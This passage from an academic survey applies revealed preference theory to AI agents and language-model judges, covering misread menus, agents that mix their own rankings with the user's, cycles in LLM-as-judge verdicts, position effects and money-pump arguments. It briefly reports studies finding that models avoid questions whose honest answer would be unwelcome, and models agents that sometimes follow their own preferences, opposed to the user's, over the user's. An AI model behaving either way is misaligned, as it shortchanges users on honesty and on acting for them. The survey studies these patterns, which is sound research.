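Johanna Thoma, in *In Defence of Revealed Preference Theory* (2021), replies that the objection is weaker than it seems. The observer must describe the options as the chooser understands them, but she can still define preference as a pattern of choice among options described this way. Under such a description, the coding agent chose "delete temporary files", and the observer can infer nothing about photographs from that choice. This answers the objection to the definition of preference, but the observer still has the practical problem of finding out how the agent understood its options.

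Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, have a language model state its probabilities for the unknown facts as well as its decision. They then estimate how heavily the model must weigh each kind of error for its decisions to make sense. This lets them estimate how much of the loss from a model's decisions comes from false beliefs and how much from misaligned preferences. These estimates are only as good as the stated probabilities. According to Andrews, earlier work by Yamin and colleagues found that the probabilities models report do not fully explain their choices.

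### Agents that misread the menu

An agent can also be wrong about which candidates are available. Kops and Tsakas, whose agent recommended a political science paper as economics, work out what an observer can infer from such an agent's choices. The agent has a strict ranking but applies it to its own reading of the menu, which may omit candidates or add others. They assume only that this reading is monotonic, meaning that adding candidates to a menu never removes any from the agent's reading of it.

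The usual arrows are no longer valid, because an agent that takes A from {A, B} may have overlooked B. To conclude that the agent ranks A above B, the observer needs evidence that it considered B. She has that evidence if the agent returned B from a smaller menu contained in the one where it returned A, since monotonicity implies that it also considered B on the larger menu. Kops and Tsakas prove that some monotonic reading and some strict ranking together explain every recommendation if and only if the arrows drawn this way contain no cycle.

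If an agent meets the condition, misreading could account for all its apparent inconsistencies, but the agent may still not share the user's ranking. For example, an agent might recommend A from every menu, including menus without A. Its recommendation never changes, so there are no arrows and no cycle. The agent may read every menu as containing A alone, in which case any ranking fits, even one with A last. Kops and Tsakas give a less extreme example with three options, in which the recommendations show that the agent ranks x above y, but z could come first, second or last. They conclude that every recommendation may suit the user even if the agent's preferences differ from hers.

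Misreading can explain only some cycles, though, and menus with one candidate are the most informative test of whether it does. Suppose an agent returns A when only A is on the menu, and does the same for B and D. By monotonicity, it then considers each candidate on every menu that includes that candidate. If the agent still cycles on the three pairs, this kind of misreading cannot explain the cycle.

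To recover the whole ranking, Kops and Tsakas add a stronger assumption, double monotonicity: the agent's reading of one menu contains its reading of another only if the first menu contains the second. This allows only one kind of error, a consistent relabelling in which the agent takes each candidate for exactly one candidate and no two for the same one. The observer can then see what the agent takes x for by offering x alone, and work out its ranking from the other menus. The recommendations may still be useless. In one of their examples, the agent takes x for y, y for z and z for x, and recommends x when the user offers only y and z.

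The last assumption, idempotence, is that applying the reading a second time changes nothing. The only relabelling with this property leaves every candidate as it is, so double monotonicity and idempotence together imply that the agent reads every menu correctly. Its choices then satisfy the weak axiom, and ordinary revealed preference applies. In this model, the observer must therefore give up most of the generality she started with to identify the ranking fully.

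### Agents that follow two rankings

An agent that works for a user may sometimes follow the user's preferences and sometimes its own. Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, asks when an observer can separate the two. He assumes that both the user and the agent follow the Luce rule, under which each candidate has a fixed positive score and is chosen with probability equal to its score divided by the total score of all candidates on the menu. With probability α, which he calls compliance, the agent chooses by the user's scores, and otherwise it chooses by its own. He defines alignment separately, as how similar the two sets of scores are.

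In his example, the observer knows the first two rows of this table and wants to find the third.

| Probability of choosing | x from {x, y, z} | y from {x, y, z} | x from {x, y} | y from {x, y} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user | 1/2 | 1/3 | 3/5 | 2/5 |
| The agent, working for the user | 1/3 | 1/3 | 7/15 | 8/15 |
| The agent, by its own scores | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Under the Luce rule, the odds between x and y are the same on every menu. The user's odds are 3 to 2 in favour of x on both menus. The agent's are even on the larger menu but 8 to 7 in favour of y on the smaller one, so it can't be following a single set of scores. For any guess at α, the observer can subtract that share of the user's probabilities from the agent's and check whether the remainder has the same odds on both menus, which happens only when α = 1/2. Rescaling the remainder gives the third row, with odds of 2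 to 1 in favour of y on both menus. The agent's own scores for x, y and z are in the proportions 1, 2 and 3, while the user's are 3, 2 and 1, so the agent's own ranking is the reverse of the user's even though it picks each of the three equally often from the full menu.

The method gives a unique answer whenever the agent's probabilities differ from the user's. If they are identical, the agent may be fully aligned or fully compliant, and no amount of choice data can distinguish the two. Suleymanov points out that the distinction matters because the user loses little if an aligned agent's preferences drift slightly, but may lose a lot if a compliant agent with opposed preferences becomes slightly less compliant.

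He also considers an observer who sees only the agent's choices. With at least four candidates, she can recover both sets of scores except in special cases, but she can't tell which set belongs to the user. Compliance of 0.7 looks the same as compliance of 0.3 with the two sets swapped, so to identify the user's scores she has to assume either that the agent follows the user more than half the time or that it does so less than half the time.

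These results depend on the agent fitting the model, and the four-plan agent does not. A Luce chooser, or a mixture of two, behaves as if it draws a transitive ranking at random each time it chooses. The four-plan agent's probabilities around the cycle of A, B and D are too high for any crowd of people with transitive rankings to produce, so no mixture of two Luce choosers can produce them either, whatever its compliance level and scores.

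### What language models choose when the user leaves the choice open

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios. Each prompt described two portfolios by expected return and standard deviation (a measure of risk) and asked for a one-letter answer. For the seven models with public weights, the researchers read the internal scores for the two letters directly. For the five proprietary models, they relied mainly on repeated answers. None of the models reasoned before answering, so the results may not hold for models that do.

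The scores below run from 0 to 1, where 1 means full consistency. The middle column covers prompts in which both options were the same portfolio. The last column shows whether the odds of choosing one portfolio over another stayed constant when a third option, worse than both, was added.

| Model | Transitivity | Identical options | Worse third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |
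| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.987 | 0.000 | 0.802 |

The models' choices appear largely transitive, and every model preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk. But when choosing between two identical portfolios, most models gave the same letter almost every time. Even Llama's score of 0.836, the best result, corresponds to a split of about 58 to 42 between the two letters. All of the seven open models except Gemma 4 favoured the first option.

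Buchanan and Foster removed this position effect before calculating transitivity by presenting each pair in both orders and averaging the results. The high scores therefore apply to the averaged choices, while a user who asks once gets a choice that reflects both the preference and the position effect. Buchanan and Foster argue that the effect does no economic harm because either letter leads to the same portfolio. That is true when the portfolios are identical, but a fixed bonus for the first position would also decide close calls between different portfolios.

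A score of 0.122 in the last column means that adding a worse portfolio to the menu changes the odds between two others by a factor of about 15. In Suleymanov's model, unstable odds are the sign of an agent divided between its user's preferences and its own. Here the odds were unstable even though the prompt stated no user preferences. An observer who applied his formula to such an AI model could therefore mistake sensitivity to the prompt for disobedience.

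Buchanan and Foster also estimated how much return each model gives up to avoid risk. In their formula, a portfolio's value is μ − β(σ² + μ²), where μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in percent, so a higher β means more aversion to risk. All twelve estimates of β were positive, from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 (8B) to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 (8B). A portfolio with an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30% is worth 6.9 with Qwen's β and −1.4 with Ministral's. A safer portfolio, with a return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, is worth 4.6 and 3.6. By this formula, Qwen would choose the riskier portfolio and Ministral the safer one, so two users who delegated the same decision to different models without mentioning risk would get opposite investments. A user who knows how much risk she wants to take can change this by fine-tuning the model. Buchanan and Foster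 fine-tuned one model towards two chosen values of β and report that its choices matched them closely.

### Stated preferences and choices with consequences

Asking a model what it prefers would be simpler than observing its choices, but its answers don't reliably predict those choices. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, compared models' answers to 23 general questions, each in ten wordings, with their choices in specific scenarios. For example, a general question might ask whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, while the scenario describes a self-driving car that must swerve into one person, or into two, to spare five. Between the general questions and the scenarios, the probability that a model followed a given principle shifted by an average of 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

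Part of this gap probably comes from the questions. Someone can accept one death to save five but refuse two without contradiction. Another general question is whether people put looks before money when they choose a partner, which calls for a view about what people do, not the model's own preference. In the matching scenario, the model has to choose a partner in the role of Peter or Kate.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) object in *AI Revealed Preferences* that the scenarios were hypothetical too, so both halves of the comparison measured stated preferences. In their own experiments, 20 models chose between two tasks and then had to do the one they chose. The models tended to pick the shorter version more often for tedious tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative ones. They also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. The estimated effect was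 310 points on the Elo scale used for chess ratings, which means the models would choose such a question only about one time in seven over an otherwise similar question at the baseline level. More capable models had stronger preferences and fewer cycles.

Requiring the model to do the task it picks brings the experiment closer to what economists mean by a choice. In experiments with people, consequences matter because a participant who picks the wrong option is stuck with it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that for a model the only stake is which task it performs, and nobody knows whether that gives it a reason to choose differently. Their results are safest to read as evidence of what models tend to pick when they must then do the task. Developers who let an agent choose its own tasks need to predict the same thing.

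## How cycles arise and how often language models produce them

A designer who finds a cycle in a comparator's verdicts has to work out what caused it before deciding whether to treat it as a mistake. If the comparator made an error, a more careful comparison should remove the cycle. If its criteria conflict, the cycle is an accurate result, and removing it only hides the conflict.

### Majority votes over people and criteria

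In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that majority voting can produce a cycle even when every voter has a transitive ranking. Three voters are enough. If their rankings are A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, then two voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, trace the observation back to Ramon Llull, who wrote about church elections in the thirteenth century.

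A single judge can produce a cycle in the same way by preferring whichever candidate is better on most criteria. For "Intransitivity, Utility, and the Aggregation of Preference Patterns" (1954), Kenneth May asked 62 students to choose between imaginary marriage partners, two at a time. The first partner was very intelligent, plain and well off; the second was intelligent, very good-looking and poor; and the third was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. The first beats the second on intelligence and money, the second beats the third on intelligence and looks, and the third beats the first on looks and money. Seventeen of the students made choices that formed this cycle.

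*Beyond Arrow* (2026) looks for the same pattern in HELM, a public set of language-model evaluations. It takes three measures at a time, such as accuracy, running time and length of output, and counts each as a vote on which of two models is better. It concludes that cycles are widespread when measures of accuracy and efficiency are combined. But it counts an exam subject as cyclic if any three measures produce a cycle among any three models, so a designer can't tell from this result how often a particular choice of measures would produce a cycle.

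Each verdict in such a cycle is correct by the standard used to reach it, so asking the judge again won't help. The designer can break the cycle by asking how much better each candidate is on each criterion, since one large advantage can then outweigh two small ones. But this requires a common scale for intelligence, looks and money, which many designers hope to avoid by asking for comparisons.

### Small differences that add up

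In the first section's example of a thousand cups of coffee, the drinker's preferences don't form a cycle, because she is indifferent between neighbouring cups. If someone pays her a little for each extra grain of sugar, she prefers each cup to the one before it, because it tastes the same and comes with more money. But she may still prefer the first cup to the last, which would complete a cycle.

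Warren Quinn's "The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer" (1990) describes a man whose preferences form a cycle. Doctors fit him with a device that passes an electric current through his body. It has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and he can't feel the difference between adjacent settings. Each week he may move up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never move back down. Every step looks worthwhile, yet at setting 1,000 he would be in such pain that he would gladly return all the money to be at 0 again. So he prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on up to 1,000, but he also prefers 0 to 1,000. Quinn advises him to pick a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it, even though he will want to take one more step when he gets there.

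The puzzle relies on the questionable assumption that neighbouring settings are equally painful because they feel the same. If the man can't tell setting 0 from 20 but can tell 0 from 21, he can detect a difference between 20 and 21 by comparing each with 0. If that difference matters to him, he has a reason to stop at 20 that comparing 20 directly with 21 doesn't reveal.

Amos Tversky produced a similar pattern in the laboratory for "Intransitivity of Preferences" (1969). He used five gambles, whose prizes fell from $5.00 to $4.00 in steps of 25 cents while the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24. He showed the chances as shaded parts of a disc, which looked much alike for neighbouring gambles. Some participants chose the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles but the better chance when comparing the first gamble with the last. Tversky had selected participants who showed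 this tendency in a pretest, so the experiment shows that such cycles can be systematic but not how common they are.

A comparator can do the same if it ignores differences below some threshold. Suppose it compares each new version of a program with the previous one and ignores slowdowns of less than 1%. It would accept a hundred updates in a row that each add a small feature and increase the running time by 0.9%. The program would then take almost two and a half times as long to run, and the comparator might well prefer the original. This cycle is an error because the slowdowns are real and measurable. Comparing each version with the original as well as the previous one would reveal it.

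### Changing standards, slips and position effects

The standard can also change from pair to pair. Suppose an agent is buying a laptop and compares each pair on whatever information both listings give. Laptops X and Y both list a price, and X is cheaper. Y and Z both list a weight, and Y is lighter. Z and X both list a battery life, and Z's is longer. The agent will prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X every time it compares them. Filling in the missing information may remove this cycle, or it may show that each laptop beats the next on two of the three criteria, as May's marriage partners did.

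Random error can produce cycles even without any conflict. Suppose a judge ranks A above B and B above C but gets each comparison wrong with probability e. A cycle occurs if only the verdict on A and C is wrong, or if only that verdict is right. The probability of a cycle is (1 − e)²e + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e), so with an error rate of 10%, 9% of such triples form a cycle. A single error between neighbours, such as B over A, produces a different ranking instead of a cycle, so counting cycles does not detect it. Repeating each comparison and taking the majority verdict removes cycles caused by random error, as long as the errors are independent and the judge is right more often than not.

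The position effect from the previous section also causes cycles in language models' verdicts. A judge that always picks the first option produces a cycle if the prompts show A before B, B before C and C before A. If the prompts always follow alphabetical order, the same judge produces the ranking A, B, C, with no cycle, even though it hasn't compared the options. A low rate of cycles is therefore weak evidence of good judgement unless the experimenter also varied the order.

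### What coin flips would produce

A judge that flipped a fair coin for every pair would produce a cycle among three candidates with probability 1/4, which is a useful baseline for telling whether a rate of cycles is high. Three candidates make three pairs, so there are eight equally likely patterns of verdicts, and two of them are cycles, one in each direction.

A similar argument gives the probability of a Condorcet winner among n candidates. Any given candidate wins all its n − 1 comparisons with probability 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. Two candidates can't both do this, because one of them must beat the other, so the probability that one of the n candidates does is the sum, n/2ⁿ⁻¹. That is 3/4 for three candidates, 1/2 for four and about 2% for ten.

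The number of three-way cycles can be calculated from each candidate's number of wins. In every triple that isn't a cycle, exactly one candidate beats both of the others. A candidate with s wins does this in s(s − 1)/2 triples, so subtracting these from the total number of triples gives the number of cycles. In the four-plan example, A and B win two comparisons each and C and D win one each, which gives 4 − 1 − 1 = 2 cycles. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) gives the maximum as n(n² − 4)/24 for even n and n(n² − 1)/24 for odd n. For four candidates the maximum is 2, which the example reaches.

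Real comparators should do much better than coin flips, because candidates usually differ in quality and a useful comparator detects at least the large differences. If one of ten candidates beats each of the others with probability 0.9, independently, it wins all nine comparisons 39% of the time. Pokharel and colleagues analyze a model in which n candidates are evenly spaced on a scale of quality and the comparator makes fewer mistakes on wider gaps. Adding candidates extends the scale, so a growing majority of triples contains candidates that are easy to tell apart, and the share of triples that cycle falls roughly as 1/n².

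They then tested three small open models, Llama 3 (8B), Qwen 2.5 (7B) and a version of DeepSeek-R1 (8B), on records of people who needed housing or emergency care. The share of cycles stayed about the same as the lists grew, and they contrast this with the model. But this result can't be used to tell whether noise or something else causes the cycles. They made the shorter lists by drawing people at random from the full list, so a random triple from a shorter list is also a random triple from the full one. The expected share is therefore the same at every length, whatever causes the cycles.

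On all four datasets, Llama had the fewest cycles of the three models, but Qwen's final rankings were the most consistent from run to run. A designer who checks only that a ranking is repeatable can therefore miss cycles in the comparisons behind it.

### Weak and strong stochastic transitivity

When a comparator returns probabilities, a designer can require more than the absence of cycles. Suppose it picks X over Y and Y over Z, each with probability at least one half. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that it also pick X over Z with probability at least one half. Strong stochastic transitivity requires that this last probability be at least as high as the larger of the other two.

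The strong condition holds whenever each candidate has one score and the probability of winning depends only on the gap between two scores and rises with it. The gap between X and Z is then the sum of the X–Y and Y–Z gaps, so it is at least as wide as either. The Bradley–Terry model, which a later section covers, has this property.

The table shows a test of every triple of the four plans. The last column applies the rule from the first section that anyone with a transitive ranking can agree with at most two of the three statements in a cycle. So for three candidates, a mix of rankings can produce the probabilities only if the sum of the first two minus the third is at most 1.

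| Plans X, Y, Z | X over Y | Y over Z | X over Z | Weak | Strong | Mix of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.65 | Holds | Fails | Possible |
| B, C, D | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.80 | Holds | Fails | Possible |
| A, B, D | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.30 | Fails | Fails | Impossible |
| A, C, D | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.30 | Fails | Fails | Possible |

So the cycle of A, C and D, unlike the cycle of A, B and D, could come from a judge who switches between several coherent rankings. Some patterns of choices satisfy the weak condition but still can't come from any mix of rankings. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a judge always picks X over Y and Y over Z but picks X over Z only half the time. No mix of rankings can produce these choices, because every ranking in the mix would have to put X above Y and Y above Z,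 and so X above Z.

### How often language-model judges cycle

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) studied AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks language models by how often a judge prefers their answers to those of one fixed model. The researchers formed four sets of three models and had two judges compare each set's answers to every instruction, showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results. Across the sets, GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were non-transitive on 4.0% to 8.5% of instructions, with the highest rate for three models of similar ability. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was 20.9% to 22.9%, close to the 25% expected if each preference were decided by a coin flip.

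Much of this was a position effect. For more than 96% of instructions, GPT-3.5-Turbo changed at least one of its three verdicts when the order changed. GPT-4-Turbo did so much less often, and averaging over both orders reduced its rate of cycles by 17% to 44% compared with showing each pair in a random order. But it still produced some cycles on instructions where none of its verdicts depended on the order. Xu and colleagues suggest that the judge applied different criteria to different pairs, as in rock-paper-scissors, though they did not identify the criteria. Letting the judge declare ties worsened both the position effect and the cycles. Having it reason before it answered reduced the position effect but increased the cycles, so the two problems need separate remedies.

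When Xu and colleagues averaged over all instructions, they found no cycle among the 20 models they ranked, but the choice of baseline still affected the ranking. When they used each model as the baseline in turn, only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout. They propose a round-robin, which compares every model with every other and uses a Bradley–Terry model to turn the results into scores. With a correction for answer length, this raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on human votes, from 95.0% to 96.4%. To reduce the number of comparisons, they also propose a method based on Swiss-system chess tournaments, which matches a new model against opponents near its estimated level. Adding one model to a list of 20 then takes 5 matches instead of a full set, with almost the same accuracy. Both methods keep the ranking from depending on one arbitrary opponent,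 but neither removes cycles from the judge's verdicts.

In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four models compare eight summaries of each of 30 articles, judging coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance separately. Depending on the judge and the criterion, only 0.8% to 4.1% of triples formed a cycle, but 33% to 67% of articles had at least one cycle.

Both figures can be right because an article's eight summaries make 56 triples, any of which could be a cycle. At a rate of 0.8% per triple, an article has 0.45 cycles on average. The fourth column of this table shows how many articles would have a cycle if every triple had the same, independent chance of being one.

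| Judge (coherence) | Triples that cycle | Articles with a cycle | Expected if spread evenly | Cycles in the worst article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.8% | 33% | 36% | 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.4% | 47% | 55% | 4 |
| Qwen 2.5 (72B) | 2.2% | 50% | 71% | 8 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 (24B) | 4.1% | 50% | 90% | 17 |

Llama's cycles appear in about as many articles as its low average implies. Mistral's are concentrated in half of the articles, and its worst article has 17 of the 20 cycles possible with eight summaries, more than the 14 that coin flips would produce on average. Some concentration is normal because a single error can create several cycles. For example, if a judge ranks eight summaries consistently except that it picks the worst over the best, the result is six cycles.

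Gupta and Kumar regard the cycles as sparse noise, partly because removing them did not help. They eliminated every cycle by reversing as few verdicts as possible, then compared the resulting ranking of the eight systems with a human ranking. Agreement was slightly higher than when systems were ranked by number of wins for Llama, slightly lower for GPT-4o mini and the same for the other two. Each change amounts to one pair of the eight systems trading places, so the test is weak evidence on whether the cycles were errors. Gupta and Kumar also do not report switching the order in which the judge saw the summaries, so a preference for one position could have made the verdicts look more consistent than they were.

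Newer models do not always have lower rates. On long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Gupta and Kumar, because the paper leaves out triples in which one answer has already beaten both of the others, and leaving them out raises the rate for any judge.

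### One noisy ranking or several

Chawla and colleagues tested whether random error around a single ranking can explain such violations. They asked seven open-weight models to compare every pair within each of four sets of 50 items, choosing the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should hit, the US city with more people, or the isotope with the longer half-life. They repeated each question with four wordings, both orders and random labels.

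Any model that gives each item one score and has the same kind of noise throughout satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, so they measured how far the observed probabilities fell short of it. Because a limited sample always shows some shortfall by chance, they simulated how large it would be if the probability of winning depended only on the gap between two items' average win rates, which they used to approximate scores. The observed shortfall exceeded the simulated one in nearly every case, and in every case when they held the wording and the order fixed. With enough repetitions, even a negligible violation becomes statistically significant, and the size of the excess varied enormously. It was typically 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 (35B) on city populations and 0.092 for OLMo 3 (7B) on the runaway car.

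The test rules out only a single ranking with the same kind of noise everywhere, so they go too far in concluding that no single ranking, however noisy, can explain the results. Plans A, B and C in the table above violate the strong condition, but the comparator still favours A over B, B over C and A over C. A single ranking fits these verdicts if some pairs are harder to compare than their distance in the ranking suggests.

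Chawla and colleagues propose that a model instead switches among several coherent rankings. Their statistical version of this idea predicted the models' choices on unseen pairs at least as well as a single ranking in most cases, with the largest gains on the runaway car and the half-lives. But it doesn't account for all the violations. Gemma 4 (31B)'s choices failed the test on the runaway car, the half-lives and the city populations, even though the fitted model needed only one ranking for each. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that errors correlated across comparisons could look like several rankings.

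When several rankings fit the choices well, they can reflect either conflicting values or confusion about facts. In the human choices about the runaway car, the largest group of answers protected children and pregnant women, while a smaller group protected doctors and executives. A designer might well want to keep that conflict visible. But DeepSeek-R1 (14B) showed the same statistical pattern on city populations. Two of the rankings inferred from its answers placed Denver third of 50 cities, while the main one placed it 41st. Denver has only one population, so this disagreement is an error to correct.

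Wasson and colleagues find less support for several rankings. They gave five models 21 pairs of moral violations, covering seven principles such as fairness, loyalty and physical care, and asked which violation in each pair was worse. Each model answered at six levels of severity and in both orders, which makes 60 sets of choices. They read the probability of each answer directly from the model, so they did not need to repeat the questions.

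Weak stochastic transitivity held in 36 of the 60 sets. The models did far better than chance, since coin flips would produce a complete ranking of seven principles in only about 1 in 400 sets. A mix of rankings could account for the choices in only 13 sets, but this test is strict. If a model picks X over Y and Y over Z with probability 0.95 each, it must pick X over Z with probability at least 0.90, and any shortfall counts as a failure. The two studies can both be right, because Chawla and colleagues asked only whether several rankings predict choices better than one, not whether they predict them perfectly.

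The order of the options is a more serious problem for the 36 successes. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity level, reversing the order gave a different ranking or different violations. At one level, Grok 4.1 Fast's ranking of the principles almost reversed. A strong preference for one position would produce such a reversal if the pairs always listed the principles in the same sequence. Some of the apparent rankings may therefore reflect only the positions of the options.

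Averaging hid these problems. After Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's twelve sets, four of the five models satisfied both conditions and ranked the principles in nearly the same way. Yet for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the model's separate sets. Combining answers can therefore produce a consistent ranking from inconsistent answers, just as it can produce a cycle from consistent rankings in Condorcet's example. The high transitivity scores on investment choices in the previous section also came from averaged answers, so they may hide similar problems.

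GPT-5.2 was the most consistent of the five, satisfying the weak condition in 10 of its 12 sets. The other two models were Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Wasson and colleagues switched off reasoning in every model and had to exclude Claude, which does not provide the probabilities they needed. GPT-5.2, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 are among the newest models in the studies described here, but none of the studies covers the stronger models released later in 2026, so their rates are not a reliable guide to current systems.

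### Filtering cycles out of the training data

Developers can also try to remove cycles through training. In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used Qwen2.5-Max to compare answers from AlpacaEval. They showed it each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if the verdict changed. When a group of answers formed a cycle, they ranked the group by number of wins and discarded the verdicts that disagreed with that ranking. They then trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5 (7B), on the remaining verdicts, about 80% of the data.

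Their measure is the share of answers that belong to any cyclic group, including groups linked partly by ties. It was 68% for Qwen2.5-Max, but this figure isn't comparable with the rates above. The four-plan example would score 100% on this measure because one cycle passes through all four plans, although only two of its four triples are cycles. The small model scored 64.3% when trained on all the data and 50.5% when trained on the filtered data. Removing a random fifth of the data had little effect, so the improvement depended on which verdicts they removed.

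The judge's agreement with people rose only slightly, from 66.5% to 67.1%, so making a judge more orderly does not necessarily make it much more accurate. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in the published version of *ELSPR* that human annotators agreed with one another on only 34.4% of the discarded pairs, compared with 52.6% of the retained pairs. They take this as a sign that the discarded data were of low quality. But people also disagree when they weigh legitimate criteria differently, and the filter removes those pairs too.

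One way to tell the difference before filtering is to have the judge compare the candidates on one criterion at a time. If its verdicts on accuracy and on brevity are each transitive but its overall verdicts form a cycle, the criteria probably conflict, and the designer has to decide how to weigh them. If the verdicts cycle on a single well-defined question, such as which city is larger, the designer can safely treat the cycle as an error.

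## Whether cyclic or missing preferences can be exploited

A common objection to cyclic preferences is that someone could use them to take the agent's money. Suppose the four-plan agent follows its comparator's majority verdicts, so it prefers B to D, A to B and D to A. It intends to carry out D, and a trader offers to let it change plans for one cent per switch. The agent pays to switch from D to B, then from B to A, and then from A back to D. It now has its original plan and three cents less, and the trader can repeat the process.

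A money pump exploits cyclic preferences by charging an agent for a series of trades that each look like an improvement but together return it to where it started. Edward's *Transitivity of preferences and well-known counterexamples* cites a 1955 paper by Donald Davidson and colleagues for the argument and illustrates it with a stamp collector. In Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a job candidate pays a dean $20 for each contract that looks better than the last, and after paying $60 is back with the first offer.

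### What the argument assumes

The argument has four premises: the agent accepts any trade that gives it something it prefers, it will pay for such a trade, its preferences stay the same throughout, and an agent that ends up worse off by its own standards is irrational. The replies about foresight and planning, covered below, challenge the first premise. The other premises also have exceptions.

The trader needs a fee so small that the agent still prefers B with the fee to D without it. Such a fee usually exists, but an agent that compares costs first, and considers other differences between plans only when their costs are equal, would never pay any fee. It can't lose money this way, but it would also choose the cheapest plan however bad it was.

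An agent whose preferences change between trades may end up back where it started, even if its preferences were never cyclic at any one time. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, describes a democracy in which one government prefers X to Y, the next prefers Y to Z and the one after that prefers Z to X. The country may pay for all three changes even though each government has consistent preferences.

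A comparator with variable output causes a similar problem. If the four-plan agent runs its comparator once per offer, it accepts all three trades with probability 0.80 × 0.60 × 0.70, or about 34%. A trader can also profit from such an agent with only two plans. An agent that holds B switches to A with probability 0.60 and then back to B with probability 0.40, so 24% of the time it pays twice and holds B again. Taking the majority verdict over many runs prevents the two-plan loss, but it makes the three-plan pump work every time.

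As for the last premise, an agent with D and three cents less is clearly worse off than it was with D. But *Rational choice* objects that losing a direct comparison is not always a reason for regret. In a cycle, every plan loses to another, so the agent can't avoid ending up with one that loses. The essay instead proposes testing whether the agent would have accepted this result if it had chosen directly from all the possible results.

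### Agents that look ahead

Dougherty's *A Deluxe Money Pump* describes the common reply that the agent may foresee the exploitation and refuse to trade at all. In the example, an agent that has reached A will pay to switch to D at the last offer, so accepting the second offer means ending with D. The agent prefers B to D, so it refuses the second offer and keeps B. It can therefore accept the first offer safely, and it ends with B for one cent. If the trader had planned two or four trades instead of three, the same reasoning would lead the agent to refuse the first one.

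This reasoning, called backward induction, works here because a refusal ends the offers. Wlodek Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) introduces a trader who keeps making offers after a refusal. In the version that *Rational choice* works through, the trader offers the same one-cent switches on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. Depending on which plan it holds, the agent may switch from D to B, from B to A, or from A to D. The table starts with Wednesday because the agent has to predict its later choices first.

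| Day | Trades already made | If it accepts, it ends with | If it refuses, it ends with | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday | 0 | B, 1 cent paid | D, nothing paid | Accept |
| Wednesday | 1 | A, 2 cents paid | B, 1 cent paid | Accept |
| Wednesday | 2 | D, 3 cents paid | A, 2 cents paid | Accept |
| Tuesday | 0 | A, 2 cents paid | B, 1 cent paid | Accept |
| Tuesday | 1 | D, 3 cents paid | A, 2 cents paid | Accept |
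| Monday | 0 | D, 3 cents paid | A, 2 cents paid | Accept |

The agent accepts all three offers and ends up with D but three cents poorer, although it could have kept D without paying by refusing all three. It doesn't refuse on Monday because it knows it would then accept on the other two days and end up with A, and it prefers D to A even when D costs three cents.

In *A centipede for intransitive preferrers* (2001), Rabinowicz later described a second problem in which looking ahead leads to a loss. But in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (2020), Gustafsson and Rabinowicz find a weakness in backward induction, which assumes that the agent would keep acting rationally, and keep trusting itself to do so, even after an irrational move. On Monday, for example, the agent predicts what it would do after refusing, but by its own reasoning refusing would be a mistake, and an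 agent that has just made one mistake might expect to make another.

To avoid this problem, they use pumps in which every recommended move ends the sequence. One can be built for the four-plan agent, which again starts with D:

- First, it can pay a cent to keep D and stop, or continue.
- If it continues, it can take A and stop, or continue again.
- If it continues again, it must choose between B and D, both free.

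At the last choice, the agent would take B over D. At the second, it would take A, because it prefers A to B and continuing leads to B. At the first, it pays the cent for D, because it prefers D to A and continuing leads to A. It could have had the same plan for nothing by continuing to the last choice and taking D there.

The agent can reach this conclusion without trusting itself after a mistake. If continuing at the first choice were rational, the agent would still trust itself at the second choice and would take A there. But paying to keep D is better than getting A, so continuing is not rational. The agent doesn't need to predict the result of paying, because paying ends the sequence.

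### Agents that keep to a plan

An agent can avoid even these pumps by resolute choice, which means making a plan at the start and keeping to it. In the last example, it would plan to continue twice and then take D without paying. At the final choice it prefers B, so keeping to the plan means overruling its comparator.

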